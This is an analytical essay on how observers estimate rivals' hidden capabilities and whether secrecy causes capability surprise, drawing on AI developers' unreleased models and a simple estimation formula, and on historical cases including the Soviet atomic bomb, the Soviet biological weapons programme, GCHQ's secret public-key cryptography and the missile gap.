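# Estimating rivals' undisclosed AI capabilities, and whether secrecy causes capability surprise

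## What capability surprise means and how a rival's capabilities are estimated

Capability surprise is a defence-planning term for cases in which a rival proves able to do something that an observer had expected later, at a lower level, or not at all. The observer may be an intelligence agency watching a foreign weapons programme, or an artificial intelligence (AI) company watching a competitor. The observer sees part of what the rival has and must estimate the rest. AI developers put some of their models on sale, where anyone can test them, and keep others in-house for months or longer. Whether developers that keep more back surprise others more often depends on what counts as a surprise and on how observers make their estimates.

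### Surprise as an error in an estimate

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of research in the US Army, describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. For capabilities, this mismatch can, at least in principle, be measured as the rival's true capability minus the observer's estimate of it. If the difference is positive, the observer has underestimated the rival and is open to surprise. An observer who overestimates the rival spends money on a threat that does not exist and is alarmed without cause.

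Estimates can also be wrong about when a capability will arrive. On 9 October 1903, the *New York Times* ran an article predicting that a working flying machine was one million to ten million years away. The same day, Orville Wright noted in his diary that assembly of the Wrights' machine had begun. The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, used the story to show how wrong conventional wisdom can be.

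Some official bodies define surprise differently. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), written for US naval forces, applies the word to any event or capability that could affect a mission's outcome and for which preparations are not in place. By this definition, a navy that correctly foresees a weapon but does not prepare for it is still surprised. The council's example was an enemy cutting off access to satellites, a danger naval planners had known about for years. This definition suits an organisation whose job is to be ready, but it is less useful for studying secrecy, which affects what an observer knows and not whether anyone then pays for a countermeasure. Defining surprise as an error in the estimate separates what an observer knew from whether it prepared.

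### The official classifications

The Defense Science Board reviewed a century of surprises and sorted them into two groups. "Known" surprises are those the United States should have seen coming but did not prepare for; the board listed nuclear weapons and attacks on computer networks and in space. "Surprising" surprises are possibilities that someone might have anticipated but that were hard to pick out from hundreds or thousands of others.

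The board's main finding was that somebody had foreseen the event in nearly every case, and the failure lay in deciding which warnings to act on. This counts against the idea that concealment is the usual cause of surprise. The board listed 18 historical examples with a cause for each, and most of the causes are misjudgements of the adversary, who "wouldn't dare", was "not up to it" or was still "years away". It attributed only one surprise, the quieting of Soviet submarines, to something that went undetected. It listed even the secret Soviet biological weapons programme as a case of misunderstood culture and self-inflicted harm.

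That is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the list concerns decisions, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and has little to do with technical capability. Forecasters also look better in hindsight than they should, because when people suggest thousands of possibilities, somebody will have named the right one. Secrecy may be part of the reason a correct warning looked no better than the rest.

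A finer classification came from the Defense Warning Office of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* published it in 2009, and the 2026 study reused it with new examples.

| Type of surprise | Examples from 2009 | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough in science or engineering | None | US stealth aircraft |
| Revealed secret progress | Soviet production of biological agents | The British machine that helped break the Enigma cipher |
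| Faster pace than expected | North Korea's nuclear programme | British radar in the Battle of Britain |
| New use of existing technology | Airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001; roadside bombs in Iraq | German tank divisions in France in 1940 |

Revealed secret progress involves secrecy by definition. Secrecy can also make a rival's pace surprising, since hidden work may lead an observer to underestimate it. But a rival's pace can surprise observers even when the rival hides nothing. According to the symposium behind the 2009 volume, technology transfer often puts a country ahead of where others had projected it would be. The Defense Science Board found that American officials assumed adversaries would field new systems as slowly as the Pentagon does.

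A breakthrough is surprising because it is new, perhaps even to the people who make it. Secrecy can then delay outsiders from learning about it, as it did with stealth aircraft, which the United States began to develop in a highly classified programme in the 1970s. The design drew on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, so stealth surprised the Soviet Union even though the underlying science came from there. Surprise depends least on secrecy when it comes from new uses of existing technology. An adversary can hide its plan, but the components are visible, and the board observed that written doctrine and live exercises often contain signs of the plan.

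According to the *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010), the mere existence of a new technology rarely surprises a military force. Old technologies used in new roles and expected technologies that arrive early do so more often. This is a panel's judgement, not a count of cases. If it is right, secrecy is at most one of several causes of the most common surprises.

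### Four respects in which development can be closed

In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer may be open about its source code and guarded about its data, or publish its science and say nothing of its goals. For someone trying to estimate a rival's capability, four things matter:

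- the weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside a model and that anyone who holds them can run or modify;
- the methods by which the developer built and trained the model;
- the results, meaning how well the model does on tests;
- the existence of the model.

Withholding a model's weights does little to hide what it can do once it is released. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sells access to Claude Fable 5.2 without publishing its weights. It released the model on 9 November 2026, and two days later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported an independent score for it in *The Epoch Brief*. Keeping methods secret hinders an observer more. The observer can still see today's capability but not what produced it, which they would need to know to predict the next model. The maker of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may also keep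 its methods and training data private.

Outsiders may know that a model exists but not how good it is, because its developer has withheld the results, or they may not know that there is a model to ask about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of partial disclosure. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data, and METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about the pace of AI R&D. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders learned very little about methods. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment also identified three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training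 had ended between July and October.

### Four bases for an estimate

An observer can estimate a rival's undisclosed capabilities from the outputs the rival shows, the inputs it consumes, what people say or leak, and analogy with the observer's own programme.

Outputs include products, papers, demonstrations and test scores. The standard measure in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, which lets observers compare different models on the same test. But a single benchmark covers a narrow range of skill and is no longer useful once the best models get almost everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150 on it, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. A high score does not guarantee good work. In *How good are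 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Inputs are harder to hide, because chips and power stations are large and somebody has to sell them. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 10%. Such figures suggest limits on what a developer can attempt, but they are a weaker guide to what it achieves with that capacity. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. An analyst who only counted chips would have missed this speed-up, most of which came from AI helping with the research.

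Human sources include spies, defectors, talkative employees, leaked documents and invited inspectors. They can provide information that no other source can. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the pace of AI development, since most research happens inside the leading laboratories. METR's team had the scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. METR reported that both it and Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain, so an insider's account may also be a guess.

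Observers fill gaps in their evidence about a rival by analogy with their own work. If a task took their own engineers five years, they may suppose that it will take the rival about five. Analysts call the careless form of this mirror-imaging, and participants in the National Academies symposium worried that Americans too often judged an adversary's intentions by American assumptions. Michael Handel, a professor at the US Naval War College quoted in the National Academies' 2026 study, partly defends the habit. In the Second World War, Germany tested metallic chaff, which confuses radar, but dropped the project for fear that Britain would hear of it. Britain developed chaff anyway and used it against German radar. Handel concluded that it is more prudent to assume that the enemy knows as much as oneself. The two positions are compatible, because analogy is a fair guide to what a competent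 rival could build but a bad guide to how fast the rival will build it or what it will dare to do with it.

### A simple estimate, and how it goes wrong

Most estimates start from the last thing the rival showed and add something for the time since. In its simplest form:

*present capability = last public result + rate of progress × (time since release + disclosure delay)*

The disclosure delay is the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders learning of it. It belongs in the sum because a model is already old when it is released. If the developer had the model working ten months before release, it has also spent those ten months working on the model's successors.

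According to Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, or a little under 1.2 points a month, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Suppose that the leading public model came out three months ago. With a disclosure delay of one month, its developer has had four months to improve on it, and the hidden frontier would be about 5 points above the public one. With a delay of ten months, the developer has had thirteen months, and the gap would be about 15 points. This hypothetical example assumes a steady pace of improvement.

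Its use is to show where surprise comes from. Let *r* be the true monthly rate, *t* the months since release and *d* the true delay, and let *r′* and *d′* be the values that the observer assumes for the rate and the delay. The error in the estimate is then:

*error = r′ × (d − d′) + (r − r′) × (t + d)*

A long delay adds no error if the observer knows its length and has the right rate, because the observer can account for the extra months. A wrong guess about the delay does add error. An observer who assumes one month when the truth is ten will be 10.5 points too low, and the opposite mistake gives an estimate 10.5 points too high. The last term is the effect of a wrong rate. Here secrecy increases the error even when the delay is known, because a mistake about pace builds up over the whole period the observer cannot see. If the true pace were 28 points a year and the true delay ten months,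 the hidden frontier would be 30 points above the public one, but an observer who assumed 14 points a year and a one-month delay would place it only 5 points above.

Forecasters could realistically get the rate of progress wrong. Models without the reasoning feature had improved by 6 points a year on the same index, so anyone projecting that trend past September 2024 would have underestimated capabilities by a growing margin. Public scores may also understate a change of pace while it is happening. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors) that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

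Even when nothing is hidden, the trend gives only a rough estimate of capabilities. Epoch AI's trend line gives a score of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model of about 164.5 to 174. That range equals about eight months of progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of it, five points above the previous record, though Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that this was one data point. An outsider cannot tell from a single score whether a jump of this size reflects a long disclosure delay, a faster pace of progress or ordinary scatter.

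The claim is that closed development makes capability surprise more likely, larger, or both. In terms of the formula, this is true if secrecy worsens observers' guesses about delay and pace, and observers don't allow for their own ignorance. However, Bostrom argued that opening up existing research speeds the spread of the best current techniques. A follower who can copy them may advance faster than its own record would suggest, so openness could reduce surprise about the leader but increase it about everyone else. Lists of past surprises, such as the Defense Science Board's, cannot show which effect is stronger, because they leave out secret programmes that analysts judged correctly and open programmes that surprised nobody.

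## Secret programmes that intelligence underestimated

Declassified files let readers compare an old estimate with the evidence its writers had. The fullest such record concerns the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the date American intelligence had called most probable.

### Estimating the Soviet bomb from uranium ore

The estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and, until 1947, for its forerunner. Many of ORE's nuclear specialists came from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that these specialists expected to follow Soviet work through published papers, with some help from agents. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic research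 openly when the Second World War began. By March 1948 the CIA's field staff were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union.

The Soviet state tried hard to keep its nuclear programme secret. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed nuclear cities that appeared on no map. Uranium went by codenames such as lead, tar and phosphorus, which changed from time to time. The project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, urged moving the first plutonium plant to a lakeside site, because elsewhere it would have needed cooling towers, and their steam might have revealed its location. A former head of the plant's purification shop recalled sending off boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much plutonium they contained.

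The analysts could not see the Soviet project, so they looked for whatever might hold it back. A reactor needs uranium, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2% uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium. An Anglo-American trust took control of sources abroad, and from April 1946 export controls covered equipment that could help to process uranium. The analysts concluded that these shortages would slow the Soviets down.

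American analysts used the pace of their own country's bomb project to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from that stage to their first test in July 1945, so at the same pace the first Soviet bomb could arrive in January 1950 at the earliest. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, acknowledged that analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project their information forward.

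| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

In 1946 ORE described its own figures as educated guesswork at best. Over the next three years it narrowed its forecast but moved it further from the actual date. The last entry in the table dates from five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the subject, notes that ORE repeated its forecast of mid-1953 on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, because its analysts had so little contact with the people studying the fallout.

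By the summer of 1949 the analysts had some firm evidence, but it concerned the wrong kind of reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually heavy water or very pure graphite. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate reports definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. The Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 using heavy water alone, according to the note. It did not rule out graphite, which the Soviets in fact used. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* says Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that the project had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

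### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the ore estimate came from East Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin that a former I. G. Farben chemical plant at Bitterfeld had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. By mid-January 1947 further reports had put the Soviet requirement at 30 tons a month, purified by distillation.

In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, describes how they worked out what the calcium was for. They first looked for an innocent explanation. American firms made only three to five tons of the metal a year for non-atomic purposes. Wartime Germany had used about five tons a month in radio tubes, at lower purity, and more in alloys for railway bearings. Nobody could find an ordinary use for 30 tons a month of distilled calcium. Frank Spedding, an American metallurgist,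 explained that calcium reacts with uranium fluoride to produce uranium metal. The calcium has to be very pure because even traces of boron in the uranium would absorb neutrons and stop a chain reaction.

Other evidence supported this. An agent with access to the plant's records supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium for Germany during the war, was working there. Later that year Spedding tested samples from Bitterfeld and found that they met American atomic standards.

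The analysts could then estimate uranium production from the calcium figures. Steury puts it at up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Lowenhaupt traces a figure of 50 to 60 tons to plans drawn up at Bitterfeld for calcium plants inside the Soviet Union, so it reflects planned, not actual, production. Even so, it was far too high to fit the ore estimate, which put Soviet supplies at 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At that rate, the supplies would have run out in about four years.

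The June 1947 report took the calcium as a sign that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors, but judged that the known ore could not fuel them. It concluded that the programme was going badly, rather than that one of the two figures was wrong. The Soviets had been mining usable uranium in the Urals since at least 1946. Western analysts had no direct evidence of these deposits, but they could have inferred from the calcium that the Soviets had found ore somewhere.

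Steury finds it incredible that ORE paid the Bitterfeld reports so little attention. Lowenhaupt's account suggests that the analysts compromised between the calcium evidence and the ore estimate. By mid-1949 the Soviets had stockpiled 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium, but the ore estimate put the probable uranium supply at 850 tons and the possible supply at 1,320. The analysts therefore assumed one large reactor where the calcium suggested two. This was a reasonable guess about scale, since the first Soviet production reactor turned out to be smaller than they had assumed, though others soon followed.

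In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves, and it raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to have by 1955. But it still thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, even though a shortage of uranium had been the main reason to expect a late one.

### How much of the error came from secrecy

The first Soviet reactor achieved a chain reaction in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946, but American analysts believed this had happened in mid- to late 1947. Counting 31 months from late 1947 gives mid-1950, the earliest date in their later estimates for a Soviet bomb, while the same count from the true date gives late July 1949, about a month before the first Soviet bomb test.

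American experience was therefore a better guide than Steury allows when he concludes that it offered no valid timeline. It gave almost exactly the right time for the last stage, from reactor to bomb. That may have been partly luck, since stolen information sped the Soviets up and poor ore slowed them down. But the earliest date was off by about ten months mostly because the estimate used the wrong starting point, and the Soviets had hidden the right one.

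The most probable date was three years after the earliest one, and much of that gap came from the analysts' belief in a uranium shortage. Secrecy contributed here too, by hiding the Ural mines. But the analysts had good evidence against the shortage and gave it too little weight, so this larger part of the error was mainly a failure of analysis.

The analysts even had a clue to when the reactor started running. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity limits for the calcium that they had derived from theory alone, and in February 1947 they sent much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realised that the Soviets had run a reactor between the two orders, but at the time the analysts attributed the change to measurements on a small mock-up.

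Participants and historians have given several reasons for the misreading. Lowenhaupt calls it hubris, because nobody considered that the Soviets might know exactly what they were doing and that the American ore figures might be too low. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training were used to hard data and may have distrusted agents' reports. Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained a month after the test that the estimates had rested entirely on geological reasoning. Distrust of agents fits the record well, since analysts gave more weight to prewar surveys than to shipping papers and laboratory tests.

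Lack of attention explains less of the underestimate. Steury notes that none of the roughly 80 estimates ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. But the State Department note refers to separate six-monthly reports on the bomb, so somebody was reviewing it regularly.

Mirror-imaging also misled the analysts. The Soviet purity limits were strict enough for a graphite reactor, and a heavy-water reactor would have tolerated less pure uranium, so the limits should have suggested graphite. Lowenhaupt thinks the analysts missed this because American engineers had learned to make very pure uranium and used it in both kinds of reactor.

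Finally, until at least 1950, ORE did not believe that Soviet spies had gained anything from the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. They also learned from what Washington had published, including an official 1945 account of the project, and had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Part of the surprise therefore came from American knowledge that had reached the Soviet Union through espionage and public disclosure.

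An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test over the North Pacific on 3 September 1949, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He was comparing the test with the earliest date in the estimates, which it preceded by a few months. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, which was almost four years after the test.

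### Germ weapons behind a civilian front

Nuclear bombs require materials that have few other uses, some of which have to travel by rail, whereas the equipment for making biological weapons is much like a vaccine factory's. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for some 16 years.

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a testimony to Congress, reports that Moscow opposed the idea at first and changed its position in 1971. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders decided at about the same time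 to build a much larger programme, which would use genetic engineering to make germs more suitable as weapons.

*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo set up an organisation, later known as Biopreparat, that passed for a group of civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises. It had 52 sites, and civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. At its height it probably employed at least 50,000 people, with another 15,000 at the Ministry of Defence's own biological facilities. According to Zilinskas, the state classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention was about to make the programme illegal.

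Western analysts were looking for Soviet germ weapons long before Biopreparat existed. *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a mid-1960s article by Lexow and Hoptman in the CIA's classified journal, reported no firm evidence of an offensive programme. The main suspected site was Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea, which a former German intelligence officer named Hirsch had identified as a test site. Photographs from 1957 showed more than 150 buildings, a walled compound and five outlying sites with towers. The analysts still had doubts, because the grids that might have measured how germs spread were small and unlike those at American proving grounds, and there was no sign of a proper airstrip. People also seemed to live on a smaller island downwind, which the analysts thought ruled out tests with live germs.

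Hirsch was right about the island. According to Zilinskas, it was in full operation by 1936, closed during the war, and reopened in the 1950s as the only Soviet site for open-air tests of every germ in the programme. The Soviets accepted risks there that the CIA's analysts had assumed they would avoid. In 1971 the wind carried smallpox virus from a test to a research ship, where a scientist caught it. Ten people fell ill in the outbreak that followed, and three died.

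Lexow and Hoptman also argued that an advanced Soviet germ weapon should have come to light by then, as nuclear and chemical weapons had, and they favoured assuming that Soviet activity was limited. But this inference holds only if germ weapons are as hard to hide as nuclear ones. The Soviet programme of those decades did turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, although Zilinskas reports that it was small compared with the nuclear programme and had stagnated by the late 1960s.

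After 1972 Western governments put less effort into looking. Davis recalls that they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and that experts moved on or retired. Davis blames "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. This is a participant's view, since *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) describes Davis as formerly in British intelligence. But the failures Davis describes are separate from anything the Soviets did to hide the programme.

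In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. The National Security Archive recounts that Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. According to The Spectator (1993), the CIA blamed weapons research. The CIA was right, but an accident at one site could not show how large the programme was. Davis writes that a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous in 1979.

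By the mid-1980s American intelligence had a fairly good idea of how the programme worked. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), an interagency memorandum that remains heavily redacted, described weapons research in secret institutes that used genetic engineering. The institutes would keep small "seed" cultures and, when needed, send them to civilian plants that could switch to making weapons within days or weeks, so there would be no large stores of the new agents to find. The memorandum also treated "yellow rain", an alleged toxin attack in South-East Asia, as established fact, though many scientists have since attributed the yellow spots to bee droppings. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* repeated that charge and accused Moscow of breaking the convention.

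Western intelligence became certain of the programme through people who had worked inside it. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network's size and its work on engineered germs. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, a more senior official, defected to the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme the same year. Alibek's *Biohazard* describes hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. These figures are hard to check because the Soviet documents remain secret. Zilinskas also notes that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about top-level decisions.

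Secrecy contributed more to the underestimate of the Soviet biological weapons programme than it had to that of the bomb. Western analysts suspected that the programme existed and, by 1985, had some idea of how it was organised, but they had no equivalent of the Bitterfeld calcium from which to calculate its size. Counting equipment would not have shown how large it was, because a fermenter for vaccines and a fermenter for anthrax look much the same in a photograph or at a customs inspection.

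American openness did not convince the Soviets that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. The United States had publicly renounced the weapons, let journalists watch their destruction and, in August 1972, shown a Soviet delegation round its former laboratories. Yet Soviet scientists later told Zilinskas and a co-author that security officers had assured them the American programme was continuing. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, and officers who believed that nothing appeared in print without official approval probably took speculative American articles as signs of policy. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American agencies also reinforced the Soviets' mistaken belief by using a double agent after November 1969 to tell Moscow that a covert programme had survived.

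### A secret that outsiders found for themselves

Unlike the bomb and Biopreparat, a discovery in mathematics doesn't need industrial plants or many thousands of workers, and in that respect it is closer to software. In the early 1970s cryptographers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly invented what is now called public-key cryptography.

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver safely. James Ellis of GCHQ argued in an internal paper in January 1970 that sharing a secret key was unnecessary. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis showed that such a system was possible in principle but did not know how to build one.

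Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a way in November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes only their product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number *m*, raises it to the power *N*, and sends the remainder after division by *N*:

*c = m^N mod N*

Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can easily recover *m* from *c*. Anyone else would have to factor *N*, which was far beyond the computers of the time if the primes were large enough. In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that others were listening to.

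Researchers outside government soon rediscovered all of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and the method Williamson had found in *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a slightly more general form of Cocks's system, now known as RSA. They did not know about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed in December 1997.

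| Idea | Found in secret | Found in the open | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for locking and unlocking | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| A working system using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

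GCHQ kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years but was ahead for only about three and a half, so a long delay in disclosure does not imply a long lead. GCHQ also gained little from being first, because it found no practical use for the system while no one else had it.

The lead was short partly because the problem was not secret. Anyone who thought about computer networks could see that strangers would need a way to share keys, and Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had devised a related scheme by 1974. The outsiders succeeded without knowing that somebody else already had, the kind of knowledge that had helped the Soviet bomb-makers most.

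Other ideas have stayed secret longer. In 1974, IBM engineers designing a cipher for the US government knew of an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which traces how small differences between messages affect their coded forms. They built the cipher to resist it and, after talks with the US National Security Agency, kept the technique to themselves. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, about 16 years later. Outsiders could study the cipher from the 1970s onward, but its published design did not include the reasoning behind it. Two examples are too few to show how long such secrets typically last, and any sample leaves out ideas that are still secret.

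A lead that depends on factories can outlast disclosure of the method. The United States tested its first bomb a little over four years before the Soviet Union did. Its lead survived the official account published in 1945 and Soviet spying because the Soviets still had to mine uranium, purify it and build reactors. Knowing the method shortened that work by a year or two. In public-key cryptography, by contrast, a follower needed little more than the method, and after 1977 any competent programmer could write a working version.

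A lead that depends on industrial resources leaves more evidence than one that depends on an idea. A reactor programme has to order calcium and ship ore, and an analyst who takes such traces seriously can estimate its size. Cocks's discovery left no trace outside GCHQ's files. AI developers can hold both kinds of lead, since large training runs need chips and electricity, while a better training method may need only a few people who understand it. Rivals are more likely to anticipate a lead in computing power than one in training methods, which can surprise them completely. A lead in methods may not last long, though, if rivals are working on the same problem.

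## False alarms and surprises that secrecy does not explain

Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only four by then.

### The missile gap

Journalists and politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". The alarm began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Until then, American forecasters had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that a "somewhat panicked reaction" to the two launches moved the forecast up to 1958 or 1959.

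The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, papers in which the agencies pooled their judgements and recorded their disagreements in footnotes. The table's separate figures for August 1960 draw on *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later count comes from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975). The 1957 figures are for missiles, and all the others are for missiles on launchers.

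| Date of estimate | Forecast for mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | CIA 150; Army and Navy 50; Air Force 200 | CIA 400; Army and Navy 200; Air Force 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current strength) | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 |

The analysts had almost no direct evidence of deployment. The August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, acknowledged that they could not positively identify any launch site outside the test range, or any troops training to use the missiles. A working group had reviewed about 95 suspected sites that spring and confirmed only the test range.

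With so little evidence, the agencies reasoned from what they thought Soviet planners would want. For the February 1960 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for a crash programme that large, and estimated 140 to 200 instead. Parkinson and Potter say the low figure matched the output of one factory and the high figure that of two.

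The agencies also assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, because they kept testing it. But the SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed huge support facilities, and ran on super-cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to field only a handful and wait for a smaller successor. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and two CIA papers that year accepted the claim as fact.

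Some analysts saw that the lack of evidence was informative. Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's guided missiles branch, used American contractors' experience to estimate that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, and nobody had seen anything of the kind. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, since U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army and Navy forecasts were the closest to the truth, though still too high. Comparison with America's own programme led analysts in the right direction here, as it had for the last stage of the Soviet bomb.

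U-2 photographs might have shown earlier whether the missile gap was real, but the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 on its way to photograph two suspected missile complexes, and the flights stopped. American satellites began returning usable pictures that August. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In satellite photographs taken that June and July, analysts identified two ICBM complexes and found that many other suspected sites were empty.

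By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought deployment most likely. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. They also gave a new range for mid-1963, which turned out to contain the true number. The Air Force dissented, putting the 1961 figure at about 50 and the 1963 figure at about 250.

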